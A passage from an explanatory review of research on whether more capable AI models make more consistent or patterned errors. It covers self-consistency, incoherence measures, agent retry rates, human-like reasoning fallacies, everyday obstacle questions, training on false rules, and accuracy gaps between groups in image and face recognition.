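Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence for the thesis in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They put short factual questions about science and trivia to Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. For every question that a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent only if all 15 meant the same thing as the original answer. As models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so the self-consistent share of errors grew. The all-or-nothing definition could exaggerate this growth. An error that recurs in 14 of 15 samples counts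 as inconsistent, so a larger model may have moved errors into the self-consistent category by repeating the same mistakes only slightly more often.

Self-consistent errors are also harder to detect. One common detection method samples several answers and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error. Tan and colleagues scored such methods by how often they rank a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5. On trivia questions answered by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the method scored 0.91 for inconsistent errors and 0.45 for self-consistent ones.

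Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, on the artificial task of imitating an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance, so incoherence rose with size. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

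However, that experiment is weak evidence about repeated errors. The models always chose their most probable output, so a second run from the same starting point would have ended in the same place. The variance came from using 4,096 different starting points. The experiment therefore tested whether a model misses in the same direction from different starting points, but not whether it makes the same mistake when asked the same question again.

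### Objections to the measure

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that incoherence can give results opposite to ordinary intuition. The KL version does so when a model answers with a single letter instead of a set of probabilities, as Qwen3 did. The formula takes the logarithm of each probability, and the logarithm of 0 is infinite, so Hägele and colleagues replaced each 0 with about 10⁻¹². With a number that small, the formula reduces to roughly

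incoherence ≈ share of runs that depart from the model's most common answer ÷ share of runs that are wrong

If the most common answer is right, these two shares are equal and incoherence is about 1, whether the model is wrong in half its runs or in one run out of 30. Suppose a small model always gets a hard question wrong, while a larger one gets it right in 20 of 30 runs. The larger model is better, but incoherence on that question has risen from 0 to 1.

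That result is sensible if the aim is to know whether the remaining errors repeat, because the larger model's ten wrong runs are not a fixed error. But incoherence is a poor guide to how erratic a model is overall, because it can rise even as the model becomes steadier. For example, if the share of runs that depart from the usual answer fell from 30% to 10% and the share that were wrong fell from 60% to 12%, incoherence would rise from 0.5 to 0.83.

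Larger models tend to do better on measures of overall consistency. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the Hot Mess data and found that most conventional measures of consistency moved in the opposite direction to incoherence. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and found that larger models changed their answers less when someone reworded the question. Both results are compatible with a rising share of variance, because they include questions the models get right.

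Different answers to the same question can all be reasonable if the question is ambiguous or the model has no reason to prefer one answer. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 questions with a clear meaning and a clear or high-stakes answer, such as whether it is safe to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times and used another model to sort the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 mainstream models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged only about 1.06 positions per question. Models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a narrow task contradicted themselves much more often. The test is designed to pick up only glaring contradictions, and it doesn't measure errors, so a model that always gave the same wrong answer would get a perfect score.

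*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post, argues that the word "incoherence" misleads. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfect, but nearly all of its tiny error would count as incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as fully coherent. The post also disputes the study's emphasis on incoherence rising with model size. It says that incoherence fell or stayed the same in most experiments as models grew, and that for Gemma 3 it fell in four of the five groups of questions.

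One of the study's researchers accepted part of this in a reply to the post, agreeing that the word had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the study measured. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for highly advanced AI. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as "inconsistent" in their summary on Anthropic's research blog. They still present the link between incoherence and longer reasoning as their most robust finding, and the criticism of the size results does not affect that finding.

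### Agents that attempt the same task several times

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or searching the web. Agents are usually graded pass or fail, which makes incoherence easier to interpret. If an agent passes a task with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence on that task is p. Over a set of tasks, incoherence is the chance that, after a randomly chosen failure, a fresh attempt at the same task would succeed.

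Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. The tasks came from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Accuracy rose substantially over 24 months of releases, but consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways.

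Their formula for consistency allows another explanation. It averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's pass rate on a task. An agent that always passes scores 1, as does one that always fails, but one that passes four times in five scores only 0.36. A weak model that fails every time can therefore score higher than a better model that sometimes solves the same tasks. The models were also run, where possible, without deliberate randomness in their choice of words, so users may see more variation than the study measured.

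In late 2026, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues tested seven newer models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, giving each model five attempts at each of 100 expert-written programming tasks selected for difficulty. In the table below, a task counts as solved only if the attempt earned full credit. The retry column is calculated from the published counts, and most of its entries are ranges because those counts don't determine an exact value.

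| Model | Average score | Solved at least once | Solved all five times | Chance that a retry succeeds after a failure | Typical spread of scores within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 47 | 9 | 10–16% | 13.6 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 36 | 15 | 5–8% | 7.3 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 25 | 1 | 5–7% | 16.9 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 9 | 1 | About 2% | 11.0 points |
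| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 5 | 0 | 1% | 10.9 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 9 | 0 | About 2% | 13.0 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 4 | 0 | 1% | 10.1 points |

On these hard tasks, the stronger models' failures were generally less repeatable, the opposite of what the thesis predicts. Much of this is arithmetic, since a model that almost never solves anything will almost never succeed on a retry. The stronger models were also more dependable on the tasks they could do. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of its 36 such tasks every time, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved only 1 of its 25. The spread of scores, which includes partial credit, shows no clear trend with capability.

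A model's capability does not determine how repeatable its failures are. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had average scores too close to separate statistically, but Opus's scores varied almost twice as much between attempts at the same task. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest Opus for users who can make several attempts and check the results, and Astra for those who need a single attempt to be right. Taking the best of five attempts would raise Opus's score by 13.6 points and Astra's by 7.7, but only for a user who could tell which attempt was best.

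GPT-6 Astra's results were also highly repeatable on easier work. *cua-speedrun* (2026) had it operate a computer on 50 tasks, five times each. In one version of the test, it solved 40 tasks every time, five some of the time and five never. It failed 33 of the 250 attempts, and 25 of those failures were on the five tasks it never solved. A retry after a failure would have succeeded about 15% of the time.

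*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that the leading companies' agents also act more consistently than open-source ones when they repeat a task. But all the open-source agents in the comparison used the same supporting software, which could account for the difference.

### Do harder tasks explain the conflicting results?

These findings are compatible if stronger models make more consistent errors on any fixed set of tasks, but people give them harder tasks, where errors are more erratic. A stronger model could then make more erratic errors in practice even though its errors on last year's tasks had become more repeatable.

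The evidence on fixed tasks is mixed. The results on Tan and colleagues' factual questions and on the easy questions in the Hot Mess study fit the explanation, but the results on the hardest Hot Mess questions and on the expert programming tasks do not.

Not all studies find that failures are more erratic on harder tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. The last column below is again calculated from the published counts.

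| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Chance that a retry succeeds after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 18 | 7 | 17–21% |
| Medium | 41 | 18 | 6 | 13–15% |
| Hard | 34 | 11 | 1 | 11–13% |

Models succeeded much less consistently on hard tasks, but their failures were, if anything, more consistent. The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance, but they don't show the increase that the explanation requires. Part of the disagreement with Hägele and colleagues comes from what counts as the same error. Pass-or-fail grading counts three failed attempts as the same error even if each failed for a different reason, while the Hot Mess study compared the wrong answers themselves.

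None of these studies measures whether people give stronger models harder tasks. Hägele and colleagues expect more powerful models to take on longer and more complex work, which is plausible, but they gave every model the same questions in their experiments. The data therefore do not establish the proposed reconciliation.

How much a model's results vary from run to run may depend more on a task's difficulty relative to the model than on difficulty itself. A model will nearly always fail a task far beyond its ability and nearly always pass one well within it, so pass-or-fail results should vary most on tasks in between. Results from *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, are consistent with this. Its two leading agents, from the GPT and Claude families, solved roughly half of the 20 problems they repeated, and their results varied more between attempts than those of the DeepSeek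 and Gemini agents. *Unsatz* notes that variance is largest when the success rate is near one half. If so, as models improve, their results on a hard task would go from consistent failure to a mix of passes and failures, and then to consistent success.

Rabanser and colleagues looked for this pattern across GAIA's three levels of difficulty but did not find it. Consistency should have been lowest at the middle level, but for most models it either rose or fell steadily as tasks became harder. Three levels may be too few to show both sides of the dip, since a weak model could already be past its limit at the second level and a strong one might not reach its limit even at the third.

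## Errors that cluster by kind of question, and why they outlast random ones

A model's errors can also cluster on certain kinds of question. Anyone can find clusters by reading through a list of errors, but predicting them in advance gives better evidence. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) took their predictions from a theory of human reasoning and asked whether stronger models' mistakes are more often ones that people also make.

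### Fallacies that people also commit

The erotetic theory of reasoning (the word means "about questions") holds that people treat what they know as a set of possible answers to a question. When new information arrives, they keep the possibilities that fit it best and drop the rest. This saves effort, but it can discard a possibility that is still open. Take this puzzle:

> Either Mary has an ace and someone else has a king, or John has a queen and someone else has a jack. Sally has a king. Must Mary have an ace?

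About 60% of people answer yes. The right answer is no, because Sally could have a king while John has the queen and another player has the jack. According to the theory, Sally's king fits the first possibility, so people drop the second and conclude that Mary has an ace. They correct the mistake if they ask what would follow if John had the queen.

Richardson and colleagues used a program that applies the theory mechanically to generate 383 problems, all of which should tempt people into a fallacy. They dressed the problems in invented settings, such as an alchemist's notes on strange substances, so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They then asked 38 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, what followed from each set of premises, if anything. For each model, they calculated

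fallacy rate = wrong answers that match the predicted fallacy ÷ all wrong answers

The main measure of capability was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The rank correlation between this rating and the fallacy rate was 0.36, and a correlation that strong would arise only about 3% of the time if the two were unrelated. With training compute as the measure, which was available for 19 of the models, the correlation was 0.49. Stronger models' errors therefore tend to be more human-like, but the relationship is loose, with Arena rating accounting for about 13% of the variation in the models' ranks on fallacy rate.

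The study fits only half of the thesis, because accuracy had practically no correlation with capability. Models got 41% of the problems right on average. If stronger models make as many errors and a larger share of those errors are fallacies, the number of fallacies should rise, but the researchers found no significant trend in that number. The effect is therefore small enough to show up in one measure and not in a closely related one.

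A weak model may also commit fewer fallacies because it misreads the premises and reaches an arbitrary conclusion. To make the predicted mistake, a model has to follow the premises well enough to draw the plausible but invalid conclusion.

Reversing the order of the premises turned 20% to 88% of fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. People show a similar effect. In the card puzzle, someone who hears about Sally's king first has no possibilities to drop yet. The fallacies therefore seem to depend on how the models take in the premises, and are not simply false beliefs that the models hold regardless of wording.

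### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in the last few errors on easy benchmarks. Developers had largely stopped using these benchmarks because leading models scored around 95%, and many people blamed the remaining errors on faulty answer keys. The researchers sampled questions from 15 benchmarks, inspected every one that at least one of several leading models got wrong, and repaired or removed the faulty ones. Faulty questions explained 77% of the errors on one set of school maths problems and 48% on another, and the rest were real mistakes by the models.

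They then read the models' reasoning on the real errors and found two patterns:

- When a question asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small usually named the first. They sometimes did so just after working out the correct order.
- On division problems, an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up an answer that was already a whole number. If 4,422 students need buses with 6 seats each, the answer is 737, but the model gave 738.

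Vendrow and colleagues checked both patterns on newly generated questions. The three models failed more than 85% of the questions about events, and Claude made the rounding error on 20% of problems whose answer was a prime number. The patterns were real, but they are poor evidence that strong models' errors are more patterned, because the three models that confused the order of events ranked 20th, 23rd and 24th out of 24 on the repaired benchmarks, and other models had no trouble with the same questions. Apparently no one has published a retest of either pattern on 2026 models, and the developers have since replaced all four models.

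A different easy question did catch out most models in a February 2026 test. It asked whether you should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away if you want to wash your car. You have to drive, because the car must be there, but only 5 of 53 models reliably gave that answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 142 everyday questions with similar unstated obstacles and put them to 14 models. The models got 84% right overall but only 62% when something had to be present at the destination. They averaged between 82% and 93% on the other four kinds of obstacle.

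A model could get all these questions right by always choosing the more cautious option. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the obstacle. If you are going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for instance, you can walk. Human raters settled the right answers before any model was tested on the questions. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

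| Model | Average error rate | Missed a real obstacle | Acted on an absent obstacle | Second kind's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.2% | 1% | 12% | 94% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.9% | 4% | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.7% | 1% | 17% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.2% | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3% | 1% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.3% | 6% | 23% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.4% | 10% | 25% | 71% |
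| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.1% | 13% | 24% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5% | 8% | 31% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29.5% | 20% | 39% | 67% |

Among the five most accurate models, 77% to 100% of errors were of the second kind, compared with 66% to 79% among the other five. This fits the thesis that as total error falls, more of the remaining errors go in the same direction. But the gap between the two error rates does not widen as models improve, so general improvement could explain much of the shift, as it did in the bell-curve example.

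How researchers score such questions can also hide or create a pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 would have looked perfect on a test that contained only real obstacles. In a separate check, Li and colleagues had a model grade answers after telling it which obstacle the original question contained. When the edited question had no obstacle, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

Questions about presence were still the main weak spot in these paired tests of models available in July 2026. When something had to be at the destination, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other obstacles. GPT-5.4 scored only 47%. But two of the ten models were close to perfect on every kind of obstacle, so not all strong models share this weakness.

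### What two upgrades did to the weak spots

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot succeed. Each request includes numbers that can lead a model to calculate an answer, when the right response is to point out the problem. The test included consecutive model versions from two companies, so we can see where an upgrade removed errors. The failure rates below are 100% minus the published success rates.

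| Why the request is impossible | Claude Opus 4.6 → 4.7 | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool can't do the job (carrying water in a slotted spoon) | 72.8% → 69.7% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
| The setting prevents it (using a lighter 50 metres under water) | 62.2% → 54.3% | 67.1% → 61.0% |
| Time or biology rules it out (buying umbrellas to stop yesterday's rain) | 51.2% → 37.5% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| An institution won't accept it (paying with a photograph of banknotes) | 48.9% → 36.9% | 54.6% → 53.6% |
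| All requests | 55.5% → 45.2% | 58.8% → 54.5% |

The Claude upgrade helped least in the category where the model was already worst. Failures there fell by only 4%, compared with about 25% in the two best categories, and the gap between the worst and best categories grew from 24 points to 33. The gap also grew on the bell-curve scale, from 0.63 to 0.85 standard deviations, so the widening is not just an effect of measuring in percentages. The GPT upgrade, which came in the same months and was tested on the same questions, showed the opposite pattern, with its largest gain in its second-worst category and almost none in its two best.

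The categories average fewer than 300 requests each, so a change of two or three points could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues also kept only requests that a strong model had failed during development. As they point out, this makes the failure rates much higher than they would be in everyday use. The choice of that model may also have influenced which categories look hard.

### How long the patterns last

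Some recurring failures disappear within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described three failures that recurred across 160 runs. The models noticed what a single action did but didn't work out the rule behind it. They mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones such as Tetris. And when they finished a level by luck, they carried their wrong theory of the game into the next one. Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 struggled to commit to any.

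The models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, so these failures make up nearly everything they did, rather than the few errors of a model that usually succeeds. The testing software also contributed to the low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the software deleted a model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, its oldest moves. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the next major model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning, so the failures from May are mostly gone.

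A pattern of errors can disappear even though the model's name stays the same. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could apply rules with exceptions, such as the conditions for an insurance claim. In March 2026, models sometimes rejected valid cases but never approved invalid ones. About six weeks later, GPT-5.4 got all 74 scenarios right in a set where it had previously made errors, and Opus 4.6's score on another set rose from 89.7% to 98.5%.

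Other errors may decline more slowly. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models from October 2025 with models from June 2026 in simulated conversations about stroke care. Typing errors fell from 41 to 4 and invented facts from 27 to 6, but the newer models still made three critical mistakes. This fits the thesis, but three mistakes are too few to establish a trend, and the totals depend on how many models each round included.

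*Blind Spots* (2026) gives evidence against the idea that more capable models make more patterned errors. It compares small models with GLM-5.2, a much stronger one, on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. The most common failures for all the models were repeating steps, ignoring part of the instructions and checking the work poorly. But each of these appeared in a smaller share of GLM-5.2's failed runs than of the small models' failed runs.

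Categories that people choose after seeing the errors can mislead them, especially when models are strong. Suppose a model makes 20 errors that have nothing in common, and a reader can describe questions by 50 unrelated features, each present in a tenth of all questions. The average feature will appear in 2 of the errors, but there is an 89% chance that at least one will appear in 5 or more. The reader could then report that a quarter of the errors come from a tenth of the questions. If the model made 200 errors, a feature would have to appear in 50 of them to account for the same share, which practically never happens by chance. Because stronger models leave fewer errors to read, people who look for patterns this way will tend to find sharper ones, even if the errors are no more clustered than before.

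The best protection is to test the category on new questions, as Vendrow and colleagues did. Li and colleagues chose their category because of a question models were known to fail, but then confirmed the weakness on a separate set of questions.

### Why consistent errors might survive training

There is a general argument for expecting patterned errors to outlast random ones:

1. Random mistakes in the training text disagree with one another, so no single wrong answer gains much support.
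2. A consistent false rule always gives the same wrong answer to a question, so a model can learn it as easily as the true rule.
3. A larger model learns more of the regularities in its training text. It will therefore shed the random mistakes but may keep the false rule.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on maths problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some versions of the training text, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In others, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov then checked whether a model gave the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one.

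With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 87% of pairs. With one false rule, the preference for correct solutions fell to chance. It seemed to recover as Krestnikov added more competing false rules. The middle column shows this for the smallest model, which had 3.5 million parameters.

| Number of false rules | Pairs in which the model preferred the correct solution | Correct solution's share of probability |
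|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 48% |
| 2 | 79% | 48% |
| 3 | 83% | 42% |
| 5 | 86% | 42% |
| 10 | 90% | 39% |

Krestnikov has since withdrawn the claim of a recovery. Suppose a model copies the frequencies in its training text and gives half its probability to the correct solution. With ten false rules, the other half is split ten ways, so each wrong solution gets 5%. The correct solution is then more probable than any single wrong one, although the model is no more likely to produce it than before. The last column avoids this problem by comparing the correct solution with all the wrong ones together, and it shows no recovery.

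The difference between random errors and a single false rule remains after the correction, but it is much smaller. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59% with random errors and 49% with one false rule, where 50% means no preference. For models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was 55% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with one false rule.

The withdrawn result still matters for the answers users see. A model that always gives its most probable answer will be right if it assigns 50% probability to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one. Random errors spread probability across many wrong answers, so the correct one can still be the most probable even if the model has no preference for the truth. When Krestnikov had the models write out solutions by this method, those trained on random errors got 31% right at the smallest size, compared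 with 21% for those trained on one false rule. At 86 million parameters, the figures were 53% and 36%.

The second premise holds only for some false rules. One rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. Although this rule was perfectly consistent, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 56% of the probability to the correct solution, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. How often a false rule appears in training also matters. When 60% of the training solutions followed a false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Models should therefore usually prefer the correct solution when the false rule is rarer, so the argument applies best to misconceptions at least as common in the training text as the correct answer.

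The evidence for the third premise is weaker. A single false rule survived at every model size, as the argument requires. But between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the advantage of the correct solution over random errors did not grow, so added capacity was not removing random mistakes any faster. The largest model tested is also far smaller than leading commercial models, and Krestnikov makes no claims about them. A model trained on far more text might reject a false rule because it conflicts with other things the model has learned. A narrow set of maths problems can hardly test this possibility.

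The argument also leaves out *post-training*, the later stage in which developers train a model on examples of good answers and on feedback on its own answers. If the feedback marks a common misconception as wrong, training can remove it, however often it appears in the text the model first learned from. But this works only for errors that the people or programs giving the feedback recognise. Richardson and colleagues suggest that post-training could help explain why stronger models' fallacies look more human. Someone who falls for the card puzzle would reward a model for the same mistake. Ansari and colleagues, who found many faults in physics benchmarks, advise developers to expect some errors in training data and feedback.

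Some patterned errors come from rules that are usually right. Walking short distances is usually good advice, but not when the trip is to a car wash and the car has to be there. Li and colleagues tested seven open models on trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For both destinations, the models leaned towards driving as the distance grew. Needing the car at the car wash made them more inclined to drive by a roughly constant amount, but six of the seven still switched from walking to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. A rule that is right in most cases reduces a model's average accuracy only slightly, so training may put little pressure on the model to learn the exceptions.

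Models often fail to use facts they have learned. When Wu and colleagues removed the distracting task and asked about the underlying obstacle, models usually identified it. The researchers also report that simple changes to the instructions greatly reduced the failures. However, every request in their test was impossible, so any instruction that made a model more likely to call a request impossible would improve its score. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, using their paired questions, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly made a model better at telling whether an obstacle was present.

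## Image and face recognition: who the remaining errors fall on

Photographs can come with a record of where they were taken or whom they show, so image recognition is a good place to check whether a model's remaining errors fall on particular groups of people. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) was an early check of this kind on 98 models. Most had learned to sort pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Others, such as CLIP, had learned from captioned pictures, in some cases 2 billion of them.

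The researchers tested the models on two collections of pictures that people around the world took of everyday things. DollarStreet has 38,000 pictures from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six regions. On DollarStreet, as models got better at ImageNet, accuracy rose almost twice as fast on pictures from Europe as on pictures from Africa. In the version published the next year, *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (2024), the gap between the two regions grows from 5.4 points among the weakest models to 19.1 among the strongest. Accuracy rose for both regions, so the better models resemble model A in the invented example rather than model B.

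On GeoDE, by contrast, better ImageNet scores didn't predict a smaller or larger gap. The gap averaged 5.0 points for ResNets, an older family of models, and was 6.5 points for the best CLIP model.

### How much of the widening is arithmetic

In the bell-curve model of two groups a fixed distance apart, the accuracy gap between them grows until overall accuracy reaches about 50%, then shrinks. DollarStreet was hard enough that many models scored below 50%, where the gap still grows as accuracy rises. One vision transformer (ViT) got 23.5% of the pictures right, with a gap of 17.1 points between Europe and Africa. If the accuracies for the two regions lie equally far above and below that average, the regions are about 0.57 standard deviations apart in the bell-curve model.

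With the distance held at 0.57, the gap is 5.4 points when average accuracy is about 5%, and 19.1 points when it is about 29%. For the gap to widen that much at a fixed distance, average accuracy would have to rise by 24 points, but Richards and colleagues report a rise of 18.9. A rise of that size, ending at 29%, would roughly double the gap, from about 9 points to 19, with accuracy rising 1.7 times as fast in Europe as in Africa. The observed gap more than tripled. This is a rough estimate from a single model's average, but it suggests that most of the widening could have happened even if better models handled the two regions no differently from worse models.

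The same reasoning can explain why GeoDE showed no trend. The ViT scored 65% there, and if weaker models scored below 50%, the gap would have grown and then shrunk as models improved. The two collections differ more in the underlying distance between regions, which on GeoDE was only about 0.13 standard deviations for the ViT, or 4.9 points.

Much larger training sets don't greatly narrow the gaps in accuracy between groups. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained three sizes of model on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs of pictures and text. Every model saw 100 billion examples, so those with smaller training sets saw the same pairs repeatedly. On DollarStreet, the gap between households with different incomes stayed between 29 and 33 points in all nine models, with no consistent trend by model size or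 amount of data. The largest models got about half of the pictures right. Near that accuracy, a fixed distance between groups produces the widest gap in points, and the gap changes least as accuracy changes. On GeoDE, where the largest models were about 95% accurate, the gap between regions fell from 3.6 points to 2.7 as the data grew. *SigLIP 2* (2025), which describes a later family of such models, also reports only a slight reduction in the income gap on DollarStreet.

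Part of the DollarStreet gap may come from how its labels were matched to ImageNet's. Some models can output only ImageNet categories, so the researchers had to map DollarStreet's labels to those categories. "Washing clothes" became "washing machine", "toilet" became "toilet seat" and "source of cool" became "electric fan". If someone photographs the tub they wash clothes in, a model that correctly labels it a tub is marked wrong. Such pictures are presumably more common from poorer households. But the mapping can't explain the whole gap, because Richards and colleagues scored the CLIP models on the original labels, and the best CLIP model still had a gap of 17.0 points.

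### When the surroundings mislead

A model can also fail particular people or objects because it relies on a *spurious correlation*, a feature that goes with the right answer in training data without being a reason for it. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, looked for this in 194 vision-language models. These models score how well a picture fits a piece of text, so they can sort pictures into any categories that someone can describe. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and the researchers gave them three tests:

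- ImageNet measures general recognition.
- CelebA has photographs of celebrities, and the model must say whether each person is blond. Blond men are rare in the collection, and models usually do worst on them.
- UrbanCars has artificial pictures, each with a car pasted onto a city or country background beside another object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model must say whether the car is a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck.

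In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object can point to the wrong answer, as when a pickup truck stands on a city street next to a traffic light. The score for CelebA and UrbanCars is worst-group accuracy. Each combination of features is a group, which gives four groups in CelebA and eight in UrbanCars.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
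| Rank correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change when only size increases | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |
| Comparisons in which the larger model did better / worse | 25 / 1 | 10 / 16 | 12 / 13 |

In the first row, model size matters less as the surroundings become more misleading. An ImageNet score is also a poor predictor of worst-group performance. Two models scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet, but 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars.

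Larger models tend to have more training data and newer designs, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. The finding that making a model larger lowers its UrbanCars score by 4.2 points comes from these comparisons. But the larger model did better in 12 of them, worse in 13 and equally well in one, and the changes ranged from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35. The standard deviation of the changes is about 24 points, so even if the 26 comparisons were independent, the average drop of 4.2 points would be less than one standard error from zero. They aren't independent, because they come from only 11 sets of models, and a set with four sizes supplies six of the comparisons.

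The matched comparisons therefore show that increasing model size is an unreliable way to improve the worst group, even though it almost always improved the ImageNet score. They don't establish that size does harm. The losses came mostly from the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 families, where the largest model did worse than the smallest in all five sets. In the other six sets, the largest model did better in four, equally well in one and worse in one. Something about how developers trained those two families may matter more than size in general, although the best UrbanCars score in the study also belongs to a SigLIP model.

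The lack of correlation is partly due to how the researchers worded the categories. When they repeated the tests with 80 different phrasings, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still much weaker than on ImageNet.

Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models make more use of context. They split the UrbanCars pictures by whether the surroundings matched the car:

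| Surroundings | Correlation of accuracy with model size | Correlation of accuracy with amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background is misleading | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object is misleading | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both are misleading | 0.16 | 0.54 |

In ordinary photographs, a vehicle next to a cow is usually a kind found in the countryside. A larger model learns more of the regularities in its training data, including this one. Like the rule about walking short distances, it is usually right, so relying on it lowers the average score only slightly. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. A direct test would be to change only the background of a picture and check whether larger models change their answers more often than smaller ones.

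Larger models tended to do a little better even when both clues were misleading (the correlation with size was slightly positive) and much better on the easy pictures, which is the pattern of model A. Worst-group accuracy looks less favourable because it depends on a single group. On a question with two possible answers, a model that tends to answer "country" will do badly on city cars in the countryside and well on country cars in the city. If a larger model leans differently, its worst group can change and its score can change a lot, which may be why the matched comparisons vary so much.

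### Face recognition

Face recognition provides the best evidence against the thesis, because some of its most accurate programs also spread their errors most evenly. A program scores how similar two photographs are, and the operator chooses a threshold above which they count as the same person. A *false match* is when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a *missed match* is when two photographs of one person score below it. Programs can compare two photographs, as at a passport gate, or search a database for a face.

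Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Operators normally use the same threshold for everyone, so if a program gives higher scores to faces from one group, that group will get more false matches and fewer missed ones.

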